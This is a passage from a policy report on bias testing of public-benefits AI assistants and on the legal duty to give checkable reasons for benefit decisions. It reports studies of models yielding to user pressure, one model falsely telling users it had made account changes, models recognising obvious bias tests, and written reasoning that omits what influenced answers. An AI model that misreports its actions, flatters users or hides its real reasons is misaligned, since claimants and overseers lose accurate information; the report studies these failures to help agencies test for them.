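More surprisingly, the rate of favourable answers outside the salary questions could differ by as much as 50 points between individual conversations, and the best predictor was the topic. People who had been chatting about job searches or writing emails were more likely to be told they qualified for benefits, and people who had discussed luxuries were less likely. When Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, guessed seven characteristics of the users, it did no better on five of them than always guessing the most common group.

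Much of the unequal treatment may therefore have little to do with who the user is. Someone who asks an assistant about a friend's expensive wedding and then about their own rent could get a worse answer about the rent because of the wedding question. A test that compares only women with men, or Black with white users, would hardly detect this. Some topics are also more common in certain groups. Younger people, for example, talk more about job searches, which lowered the salaries the models recommended to them.

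Neplenbroek and colleagues tried instructing the models not to base their advice on any user characteristics, but this worked only for the political questions. An agency would do better to start a new conversation for each question about entitlement.

### Names, statements and dialect give different verdicts

A tester has to signal a user's race or gender, and the choice of signal can determine the result. Two studies from January 2026 compared several signals.

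*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same questions with six kinds of cue about the user. For each cue, it compared answers by gender, race and age on eight sets of questions, making 24 comparisons. A name in the system prompt produced significant differences in one of the 24, real chat history in nine, and a direct statement by the user, such as "I am a woman", in 20. The models told non-binary personas more often than other personas that they could receive benefits, the opposite of what Kearney and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and mostly different cues, so it isn't clear which result would hold for a particular assistant.

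Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ran 14.8 million prompts through three models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts asked for health, salary and legal advice, but not for advice about benefits. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, one demographic cue showed an advantage for a group while another showed a disadvantage. This happened for both race and gender. A tester using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the bias in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

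The results for dialect differed most from those for the other cues. One model, OLMo 2, never classified a writer of African American English as Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than any other model's. It seems to have responded to the form of the sentences without classifying the writer at all. This matters in court because an agency can truthfully say that its assistant doesn't identify anyone's race and still be responsible for indirect discrimination.

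Models sometimes infer which social group a user belongs to. An earlier study, *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025), tested three small models, now old, on 14,000 conversations built around foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with particular groups. It used a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the user's group from the model's internal activity. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 indicated an Asian user in 98.8% of cases, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. In some cases the stereotype outweighed what users had said about themselves, so a man who talked about designing clothes could be classified as a woman. But when users asked directly about their own gender or race, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Asking an assistant what it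 assumes about people is therefore a poor substitute for testing its answers.

Names are the easiest cue to test and probably the least informative for a benefits assistant. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Bias from names may well have declined, but the study provides little evidence about dialect or chat history, and no published paired test of benefits advice seems to cover the strongest models of late 2026.

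An agency should choose which cues to test based on the information its own assistant receives. Every assistant receives the user's wording, so the agency should always test style and dialect. It should also test names if the login system passes them on, and chat history if the assistant stores it.

### Tests that mislead

Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always recognise an obvious bias test. When four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But the ties also don't show how the models would treat applicants who arrive one at a time. Testers should therefore send each version separately and make it look like an ordinary message.

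The same study nearly reported a false result. After the wording of the instructions changed, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. The two groups had different mixes of strong and weak applications, and when the researchers compared matching applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. An agency can make this mistake if it drops failed runs from one version but not the other.

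Before trusting a result of "no difference", testers can plant a difference and see whether they find it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings and recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. An agency could make a copy of its assistant omit Universal Credit from 3% of replies to hesitant writers. If its test doesn't detect the omissions, it isn't sensitive enough to rule out a real difference of that size.

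The order of options can also matter more than the person. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined models that choose from a fixed list instead of writing text, which suits jobs such as routing enquiries. Swapping two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model. One commercial model avoided choosing on 99.5% of ambiguous questions about social groups, but the probabilities behind its answers still leaned towards the stereotype. If an assistant chooses from a list of services to route people to, testers should shuffle the list and check the probabilities as well as the final choice.

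### Memory and tone

Stored memory needs a separate test, in which the same question goes to an empty account and to one with several months of unrelated chats. Research on memory systems suggests the answers may differ. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) measured how often assistants agreed with users when they should have given an objective answer. They did so in 19.3% of cases without memory, and in roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with various memory systems. The memories were true and came from ordinary use. With memory, the assistants also made more errors when using tools, which is worrying for an agent that submits forms.

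Memory can make answers less accurate as well as more agreeable. *HabitusMem* (2026) compared ways of storing a user's history. On knowledge questions, one model did better with no memory than with the full history or with any method that retrieved passages from it. A method that passed on only conclusions relevant to the request did better than the full history. These results support limiting a benefits assistant's memory to confirmed facts, although neither study covered benefits.

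The assistant's own manner may also affect its answers. *DRIP-R* (2026) studied AI agents handling retail customers' requests under ambiguous policies. Agents told to be direct refused most often, and those told to be very helpful refused least often. If a government assistant lets Ruth choose a brisk style and Dean a friendly one, the agency should check that the choice doesn't affect what each is told about an open-ended standard such as "good cause".

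### Users who press for a better answer

An assistant that gives in to pressure will give more help to people who argue than to people who accept its first reply. It will also sometimes mislead the people who argue.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with simulated users who insisted on a different answer. As a baseline, similar to the reruns in a paired test, simply asking a model to double-check changed a correct answer in 0% to 21% of conversations. When users pressed for a wrong answer, the two GPT-6 models gave way in at most 25% of conversations and Llama 3.3 70B in 96% to 100%. Llama also accepted nearly all valid corrections, simply because it accepted almost everything users proposed.

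An agency needs both figures, because if an assistant never gives way, someone whose circumstances it misunderstood can't correct it. Basta and colleagues therefore measured how much more readily a model yields when the user is right than when the user is wrong. The GPT-6 models clearly did best on this measure. Four other models became worse at telling a correction from a mistake when the user cited a source the model couldn't check. Instructing models to change their answers only on checkable evidence mostly made them less likely to give way, and made only one of the three models tried better at telling corrections from mistakes.

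How often a model gives in to a user depends heavily on the type of question. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put eight current models under three rounds of pressure. By the end, the models had adopted the user's view on 1.3% of easily checked facts, 29.7% of hard logic puzzles and 77.0% of personal choices. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than plain repetition. In the two models tested with maximum reasoning, the rate on hard puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

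A savings limit is easy to check, so an assistant should hold firm on it. Entitlement for a household with two part-time jobs and shared custody is more like the puzzle. Whether to claim at all is a personal choice, and an agreeable assistant could harm people who lack confidence by agreeing when they write that it probably isn't worth applying.

Pressure had less effect on actions. In a second experiment by Basta and colleagues, the models acted as customer-support agents that could change account details only for verified users. Five of the seven never broke that rule, including some that readily abandoned correct answers. One of the others told users it had made changes when it hadn't. Discretionary payments may have no such clear rule. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) describes an agent that treated a complaint about a $399 membership as a negotiation. Its offers changed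 as the customer kept arguing, at one point dropping from $300 to $200. A benefits agency should test how its assistant handles hardship payments and goodwill awards when a persistent claimant and a polite one present identical facts.

### What *Bridges* requires an agency to find out

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act, gives British public bodies a legal reason to run such tests. It requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty concerns how a public body makes its decisions, not the results it achieves, so the police in *Bridges* could breach it without any proof of bias.

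The manufacturer of the facial recognition software had kept its training data confidential. The Court of Appeal thought this understandable but held that it didn't relieve South Wales Police of their own duty. The police had figures on the people whom the software had matched to a watchlist, but the system deleted everyone else's data almost immediately, so nobody knew how many men and women, or Black and white people, had passed the cameras. Without those totals, nobody could calculate how often the software wrongly picked out members of each group.

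An agency that records only the claims its assistant helps to start will have no record of people who got a discouraging answer and left. A vendor's secrecy is a weak excuse for not testing a chatbot, because a paired test requires only sending it messages.

Testing also has to use the settings the public will encounter. After *Bridges*, the police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test a newer version of the software. In its 2023 report, the laboratory found no significant difference by race or sex at a strict matching threshold, but at looser thresholds the software wrongly matched Black people more often. A benefits agency could similarly miss differences in treatment if it tested the language model without the prompt and memory its assistant uses.

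The duty doesn't specify a method or a maximum gap, and a court won't necessarily fault an agency for choosing 700 pairs instead of 3,000. An agency that found the 2.4-point gap and carried on without considering what to do about it would be in a much weaker position.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A simple paired test, scoring the same childcare benefit application once as "Dutch" and once as "non-Dutch", would have exposed part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications by their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that a foreign nationality raised the score, and that officials who reviewed the highest-scoring applications didn't know why the model had selected them.

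The tax authority could reasonably check whether foreign applicants lived in the Netherlands lawfully, because entitlement depended on it, but it had no such reason to treat nationality as a sign of dishonesty. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that doing so was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

But much of the harm came after the model had made its selection. Parents who couldn't document a small contribution to their childcare costs often had to repay the entire benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. A Dutch family in the same position would have owed as much, so a paired test of the recovery rule would have revealed no problem. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a study of people's rights to evidence about algorithms, records in its table of benefits cases that the scandal ended with the government's resignation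 in 2021.

### The DWP's analyses of its fraud model

The Department for Work and Pensions has tested one of its own models, which looks for possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances (loans to people waiting for their first payment). An internal fairness analysis from February 2024 found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, and *The Guardian* reported on it in December 2024.

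The department saw no immediate concern about discrimination because an official always made the final decision. That reasoning is weak because an official who sees only the selected claims can't correct the selection. The analysis also left out race, sex, religion, sexual orientation and pregnancy.

A disparity of this kind doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. If the model flags claimants of one nationality twice as often as others, more of their claims may contain errors, or the model may be treating identical claims differently. The agency can find out which by changing the nationality on a sample of claims and rerunning the model. If the scores stay the same, some other feature is responsible. The agency would then have to ask whether that feature is a proxy for nationality, and whether it predicts fraud well enough to justify the disadvantage.

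### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most public bodies to make its welfare model fair, but the model still failed. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes how the city built Smart Check to flag welfare applications for closer investigation. The model used 15 characteristics, such as previous benefit applications and the applicant's assets. The designers deliberately left out nationality, gender and age.

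When the city tested the first version on old cases, it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, even though it had no direct information about their background. The designers gave different weights to cases in the training data, and the disparity largely disappeared. In a three-month trial on real applications in 2023, the revised model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

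The correction had worked for the old cases but not for the new ones, so a fairness result, like an accuracy result, applies only to the people and period tested. Amsterdam deserves credit for running a pilot that could fail and for stopping when the pilot failed. The clients' council, which represents welfare recipients, had opposed the project from the start and thought the city should help applicants instead.

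### When measures of fairness conflict

An agency that tests a fraud model has to decide what counts as an equal result. It might want honest people in each group to face the same risk of being flagged. It might also want the same share of flagged claims in each group to turn out to be wrong. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that a model can't generally satisfy such requirements together if wrong claims are more common in one group than another.

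The table shows why, using 1,000 claims from each of two groups and a model that catches 80% of the wrong claims in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Correct claims flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Share of correct claims flagged | 80 ÷ 900 = 8.9% | 40 ÷ 950 = 4.2% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people with correct claims are twice as likely to be flagged if they are in group A. The agency can lower group A's false alarm rate to 4.2% by requiring stronger evidence before it flags anyone in that group. Flags will then be more reliable in group A than in group B, and the model will miss more of group A's wrong claims. Where the groups differ by race or sex, using a different threshold for each may also be direct discrimination.

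Fairness testing is useful even though any model will fail some measure, because the measures describe different harms and an agency can decide which harm matters most. For a fraud model, I would give most weight to the false alarm rate, because wrongful investigations harm honest claimants. For an assistant that mentions benefits, the main harm is to eligible people who never hear of them, so the agency should compare how often the assistant fails to tell eligible people in each group. The agency should choose its main measure before it sees the results, and publish the results for the other measures too.

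The difference in error rates may also be smaller than it appears if officials have investigated group A more and so found more of its mistakes. Estimating the rates from randomly chosen claims may reduce the conflict considerably.

Paired tests of entitlement mostly avoid this difficulty. Both versions of a case have the same facts and the same correct answer, so no difference between the groups forces a trade-off, and a good enough assistant can get both right. This is a strong reason to separate the question of whether the assistant treats identical cases alike from the harder one of how prediction errors should be distributed between groups.

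### Missing data on protected characteristics

Agencies often say they can't test for discrimination because they don't know their users' ethnicity, religion or disability, and they are partly right. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the DWP's ability to test its models for unfair effects was limited, partly because many claimants don't answer its optional equality questions. Those who do answer may not be typical of the rest.

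A paired test doesn't need this information, because the tester supplies the cue. An agency can also investigate writing style without it. For example, the GOV.UK Chat team could have compared how often long and short messages got an answer in its pilot, or well-spelled and badly spelled ones. These comparisons wouldn't isolate the effect of style as well as a paired test, since short questions may also be vaguer, but they would show which differences to test properly.

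Real outcomes for protected groups are harder to measure without personal data. An agency can estimate ethnicity from names and postcodes, but the estimates are wrong for many people and tend to be worst for those who live where few others share their ethnicity. It is better to ask a random sample of users and follow up properly with those who don't reply. British data protection law specifically allows organisations to use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality. The EU's AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards.

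The Dutch scandal gives people an obvious reason to refuse. They may reasonably suspect that an agency that records their background to protect them will later use it to select them for investigation. The agency can address most of this concern by having a separate statistical body collect the answers and return only totals, so that neither the assistant nor any caseworker has access to an individual's reply.

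## Giving reasons that a person can check and contest

An assistant can pass every paired test and still get one person's claim wrong. Often only the claimant can spot the mistake, because only they know that a job ended in May or that a child moved back in. But they can't correct it unless the agency tells them what it relied on.

### What adequate reasons contain

To check a decision, a claimant needs to know which facts the agency used, which rule it applied, how it got from the facts to the result, and how to challenge it. In American law these requirements go back to the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New Yorkers had lost their welfare payments or feared losing them. The city sent people its reasons at least seven days before it stopped their payments and let them reply in writing, but they couldn't speak to the official who decided.

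The court held that recipients must get notice of the detailed reasons before payments stop, and a chance to speak, present evidence and question witnesses. It noted that people challenged these decisions because the agency had the facts wrong or had misapplied a rule to them. A claimant needs to see the facts to spot the first kind of mistake, and the rule and the reasoning to spot the second. The official must base the decision only on the law and the evidence presented at the hearing, give reasons and indicate the evidence relied on, but doesn't have to write a full legal opinion.

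New York sent letters and also had a caseworker explain the agency's doubts in a conversation. The court found no fault with this combination, but an agency that replaces the caseworker with an assistant should not assume that the same approval applies.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set the general test for how much procedure is due. A state agency reviewed Eldridge's medical reports, told him that his disability appeared to have ended, and gave him its reasons and a chance to respond. When it stopped his disability insurance, he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The opinion, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), requires courts to weigh three factors:

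1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative work that those safeguards would involve.

Eldridge lost in *Mathews v. Eldridge* because disability insurance doesn't depend on financial need, the evidence was mostly medical reports, and beneficiaries could already see that evidence and answer it in writing. The court let the hearing come after benefits stopped partly because beneficiaries received reasons beforehand, so an agency can hardly rely on *Mathews* to postpone a hearing and skimp on reasons as well.

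A rough example shows how the factors work together. Suppose 2,000 of an agency's 100,000 notices cutting benefits are wrong, and each mistake costs the recipient $3,000. If adding the facts and calculation to every notice gets another 500 mistakes corrected, claimants recover $1.5 million. Where the software already holds this information, printing it might cost 50 cents a notice, or $50,000 in total, plus the cost of extra appeals. Courts don't apply *Mathews* as arithmetic, and some losses can't sensibly be priced. But automation should make detailed reasons cheaper, which weakens the usual excuse for leaving them out.

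### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community. An assessor filled in a form about each person's needs, and software turned the answers into an annual budget. For one woman, the software started with a standard $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made further adjustments.

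Many participants' budgets fell sharply. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues) describes Larkin Seiler, whose budget dropped from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012. Participants sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. According to the Associated Press (2016), officials first called the formula a trade secret, then offered to share it under a confidentiality agreement, which the participants refused.

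The notices included the assessment and the calculation but didn't explain why the budget had gone down. The courts held that this gave people too little information to prepare a response. In the *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, Judge Lynn Winmill also found the software too unreliable to satisfy due process. The department had started with 3,512 records, but its statistical program could use only 733. Its staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants inadequate budgets, and nobody had checked how many people were affected. In the period when officials still reconsidered the tool's figures, 62% of budgets went up after this review.

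The appeals process couldn't make up for this. Officials could increase a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase nobody had defined in writing, and they didn't give reasons when they refused. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but participants couldn't use the scoring booklet as evidence because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. Many participants also had nobody to help them appeal.

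Winmill rejected the department's third draft notice over a small drafting problem that an AI system could easily repeat. The assessor could tick a single box to say that they had "observed or verified" a change. If someone else had told the assessor that a participant could now dress without help, the participant couldn't tell from the tick where the information came from. Winmill suggested separate boxes, with a space to explain any verification. A notice that reports facts as "verified by our assistant" would also need to explain how they were verified.

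The court ordered plans to test and improve the tool, define "health and safety", open the scoring material to challenge, and find each participant a suitable representative before confirming a cut. The settlement that followed included a promise of a new tool. Courthouse News reports that it also included a clearer notice and free training on appeals.

The replacement had the same problem of secrecy, because its publisher wouldn't let participants see the user's manual. The ACLU of Idaho reports that a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic". The publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again. Winmill's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, held the department in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline, mainly because it had delayed the rollout without asking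 the court. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, updated in November 2025, describes a court-appointed special master working with the parties on a new system.

Winmill accepted that nobody, including the claimants' lawyers who had taken part in the discussions, had foreseen the dispute over the manual when the department chose the tool. Agencies buying software today have been warned of such disputes, so they should make sure their contracts let them disclose scoring rules and manuals.

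### Care hours in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement about home care with an algorithm that sorted people into groups and set the hours for each group. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of paid care a week to 32, though his condition hadn't changed. *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) records the claimants' allegation that the new method cut their hours by an average of 43%.

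The algorithm caused two separate legal problems, one of which concerned the notices Arkansas sent to individuals. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal court required the notices to give reasons "as specific as reasonably practicable" and to refer to the relevant assessment answers, the person's group and the algorithm. The state didn't have to explain the algorithm's whole design. Brown and colleagues point out that the courts in Idaho and West Virginia didn't require notices to mention the algorithm. The Arkansas approach is better, because someone who thinks a nurse chose the hours will probably argue with the nurse's judgement and never question the formula.

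In the state-court case, *Ledgerwood*, the court found that the Arkansas Department of Human Services had not properly announced the new method to the public when it made the rule, according to the department's summary. A judge temporarily stopped the cuts for the plaintiffs in February 2017, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order. In May 2018 the judge barred the state from using the algorithm until it adopted the method properly. According to the Associated Press (2018), about 8,000 people received care under the system.

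The state issued an emergency rule within days, which the court blocked, and then introduced an amended tool through the ordinary procedure. The claimants had won, and many of them kept their hours for a time, but the state could not go back to relying on nurses' discretion. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the federal Medicaid agency refused to approve what it called a "subjective methodology".

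The state's handling of cuts later led to a settlement. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' side, reports that the state agreed to explain cuts better, fix its appeals process and keep key statistics, and that the payment was almost $500,000.

The litigation also exposed mistakes in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. A notice that gave only the number of hours could not have revealed these mistakes, but somebody with cerebral palsy would have had a reasonable chance of noticing the error if the notice had listed the conditions the software counted.

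### Secret scores in Houston and the Netherlands

Houston's school district used commercial software to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test results, and treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. The company that made the software kept its method secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017), a federal court found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The software also calculated teachers' scores together, so a mistake about one teacher could affect other teachers' scores.

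The court let the teachers' procedural due process claim go to trial but dismissed their other constitutional claims. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify. If the district couldn't explain a score, the remedy could be to stop using it to dismiss people, and the judge had not proposed making the company publish its trade secrets. Barring the use of unexplained scores seems right for benefits too, because a vendor's commercial interest in secrecy shouldn't stop a claimant from contesting a decision.

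The Dutch government's SyRI system linked work, tax, housing, benefits and other records to identify people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. They didn't publish the model or its risk indicators, and didn't automatically tell people about the reports on them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation violated the right to private life in article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because people couldn't verify how the system worked or defend themselves against its results. The court declared the legislation non-binding, and the government didn't appeal.

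A SyRI report didn't stop anyone's payment, so the ruling helps people selected by software for investigation, who usually have no right to reasons at that stage. An agency needn't reveal every fraud signal to a suspect, but it should be able to give a court or regulator enough information to check those signals.

### Why courts prefer procedural grounds

Giulia Cusenza of the University of Udine analysed 44 American court cases, filed since 2010, about governments' use of AI. She reports in The Regulatory Review's *What Do U.S. Courts Say About the Use of AI?* that the decisions rested almost exclusively on procedural grounds, especially due process. The table lists the six requirements she draws from these decisions and a way for a benefits agency to meet each.

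| What courts expect | How a benefits agency could meet it |
|---|---|
| Adequate notice and explanation | List the facts, their sources and the calculation in plain language |
| A meaningful way to contest the decision | Allow enough time, offer help and accept appeals whatever the assistant predicts |
| Access to data and technical information | Release the scoring sheet and the rules that affected the result |
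| Human oversight | Involve an official in the decision, or offer immediate review before it takes effect |
| Public consultation when the system makes a new rule | Consult on any instruction that adds a condition to the law |
| Assessment before and during use | Involve users, repeat the tests and commission independent audits |

The requirements are a sensible checklist, but a list built from reported disputes can't guarantee that an agency will win the next one.

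Procedural claims are attractive because the claimant can win without proving how many care hours they should have had. But the state can sometimes respond by improving its letter and keeping much the same formula, as Arkansas did with its rulemaking. The Idaho case is a partial exception, because the court found that the tool produced arbitrary results. The humanities grants ruling also went beyond procedure.

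A person with a good procedural argument may still raise it too late. Nebraska told Gillian Filyaw in April 2024 that she no longer qualified for Medicaid, and she sued over the quality of the notice. According to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*, a federal appeals court held in August 2025 that she had alleged no ongoing violation, so the state's constitutional immunity barred the relief she wanted. Most other appeals courts that had considered the issue had taken the opposite view.

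### The European right to an explanation

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment, and the customer wanted to know how the credit company had made that assessment.

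The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to get the result. A complicated formula isn't enough, because most people can't use one, and neither is a technical description of every step. Telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which balances the interests case by case.

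A benefits agency that uses a rules engine can easily meet this standard, for example by telling a claimant that five more hours of care would have satisfied the rule. The standard is harder to meet when a language model has influenced the decision, because the words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is only a plausible account of what might have affected the model's output.

The EU's Court of Justice had already treated the German credit bureau SCHUFA's scores as automated decisions when lenders rely on them heavily. On 21 October 2026, SCHUFA won all four of its appeals in a dispute over trade secrecy at Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the cases went back to a lower court in Dresden. But Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the written reasons are much less favourable to the company than the result.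 Where a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other, and it can't refuse by making a general claim of secrecy.

The Dresden court must now check whether each score played that role, and the claimants must redraft two requests that the judges found too vague. The Federal Court also doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Claimants may face a similar problem with an agency that explains a general risk score but not the one that affected their case.

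In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court went beyond individual explanations and ordered access to the source code of a government program called BOSCO. Electricity companies use BOSCO to check whether customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio, an organisation that campaigns for open government, had asked for the code after finding that the program was refusing people who were entitled to the discount. The government had refused, citing intellectual property and security, and the lower courts had agreed.

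Source code is useless to most claimants, but an organisation like Civio can use it to find a mistake that affects thousands of them. An agency should therefore publish its coded rules, and also explain individual results so that claimants can check the facts it used about them.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that are based on a high-risk system and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. If that person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the data protection rules on solely automated decisions, this right can apply when an official makes the final decision. The right doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it.

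Claimants will probably struggle to use article 86 before 2 December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for public benefits to that date. The later date of 2 August 2028 applies to AI in regulated products, so it doesn't affect benefits decisions.

Claimants in Britain already have a right to a written explanation of benefit decisions they can appeal, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. That right is valuable, but outsiders know little about the software used in the decisions. In September 2025, a register kept by the Public Law Project listed nine automated welfare tools, six rated low for transparency and three rated medium.

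### Why a model's own account may be wrong

A faithful explanation states what produced the result. When a language model is asked why it refused a claim, it generates new text, as it would for any other question, and that text may not describe how it made the decision. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer may also fail to describe how they reached the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Explanations that left out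 the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of ordinary questions without planted hints. Each pair asked whether one thing was larger or later than another, then reversed the comparison. Some models answered "yes" to both questions and justified each answer differently. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of pattern on 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning showed it on 0.04%.

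These percentages measure different things. Chen and colleagues studied only cases where a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions that arose without prompting. Better models may contradict themselves very rarely and still fail to mention what influenced them. The evaluation organisation METR found in 2025 that models nearly always revealed a hint in their reasoning when the hint was too complicated to use without working through it. This is reassuring for long calculations, but less so for dialect, because a model can respond to someone's dialect without working anything out.

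Studies of bias also suggest that a model's stated reasons can omit what influenced its decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found differences of up to 12% in how often models recommended job applicants of different races and sexes for interview. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias. Tonneau and colleagues found that OLMo 2 responded to dialect without ever identifying the writers as Black, so race could hardly have appeared among its stated reasons.

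Most of the models in the 2025 experiments are now out of date. Newer ones may well give more accurate accounts, but an agency can't assume that they do. If a model influenced a decision, the agency can learn more from a paired test on the facts of that case than from the model's own account.

### Explanations built from a record

The alternative is to build the explanation from what the system recorded while making the decision. The rules engine can store each fact alongside the claimant's own words, each rule with its version, and the result of every step. Software then puts these into a notice.

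| | Written by the model afterwards | Built from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The model's account of the decision | Stored facts, rules and calculations |
| Faithfulness | Unknown without separate tests | Reliable for the engine's steps, but the facts may be wrong |
| Readability | Usually good, and easy to adapt | Often stiff |
| Discretionary decisions | Fluent reasons that may not be the official's | The official must record reasons at the time |

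An agency can get most of the advantages of both by letting the model reword the recorded explanation. Software should then check that the reworded notice keeps every fact, figure, rule and deadline and adds no new reason for the decision. The checker that researchers built for California's food-assistance notices makes some of these checks. If a reworded notice fails, the agency can send the original wording.

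Courts have long distrusted reasons that officials produce after the event. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. In *Ermakov* (1996), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a council defend a housing decision with reasons that contradicted its original letter. Reasons that a model writes for a finished decision are open to the same objection, and an official who signs them may not know if they are wrong.

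If the model misread what a claimant wrote, the notice will repeat the error, which is a good reason to quote the claimant's own words in it. The record can't show that the rule is lawful, but it may reveal that it isn't. If a Robodebt letter had stated "we divided your annual income by 26", a casual worker would have known exactly what to dispute.

An official who makes a discretionary decision needs to give the reasons for it. The model can correct the grammar or explain a legal term, but it shouldn't fill a blank box with its own guess about why the official refused. If the official can't give a reason, better wording won't solve the agency's problem.

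### Whether personalised explanations discourage appeals

*Goldberg* supports fitting explanations to the reader, because the court required hearings to suit people's "capacities and circumstances". In Idaho, a service coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the budget notice. Sending everyone the same letter would not have given those clients an equal chance to check the decision. A claimant who can ask follow-up questions outside office hours, in a second language, may find a mistake they would otherwise have missed.

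The same skill can make a wrong refusal sound right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues staged debates in which some opponents knew basic facts about the participant, such as age and politics. With that information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive.

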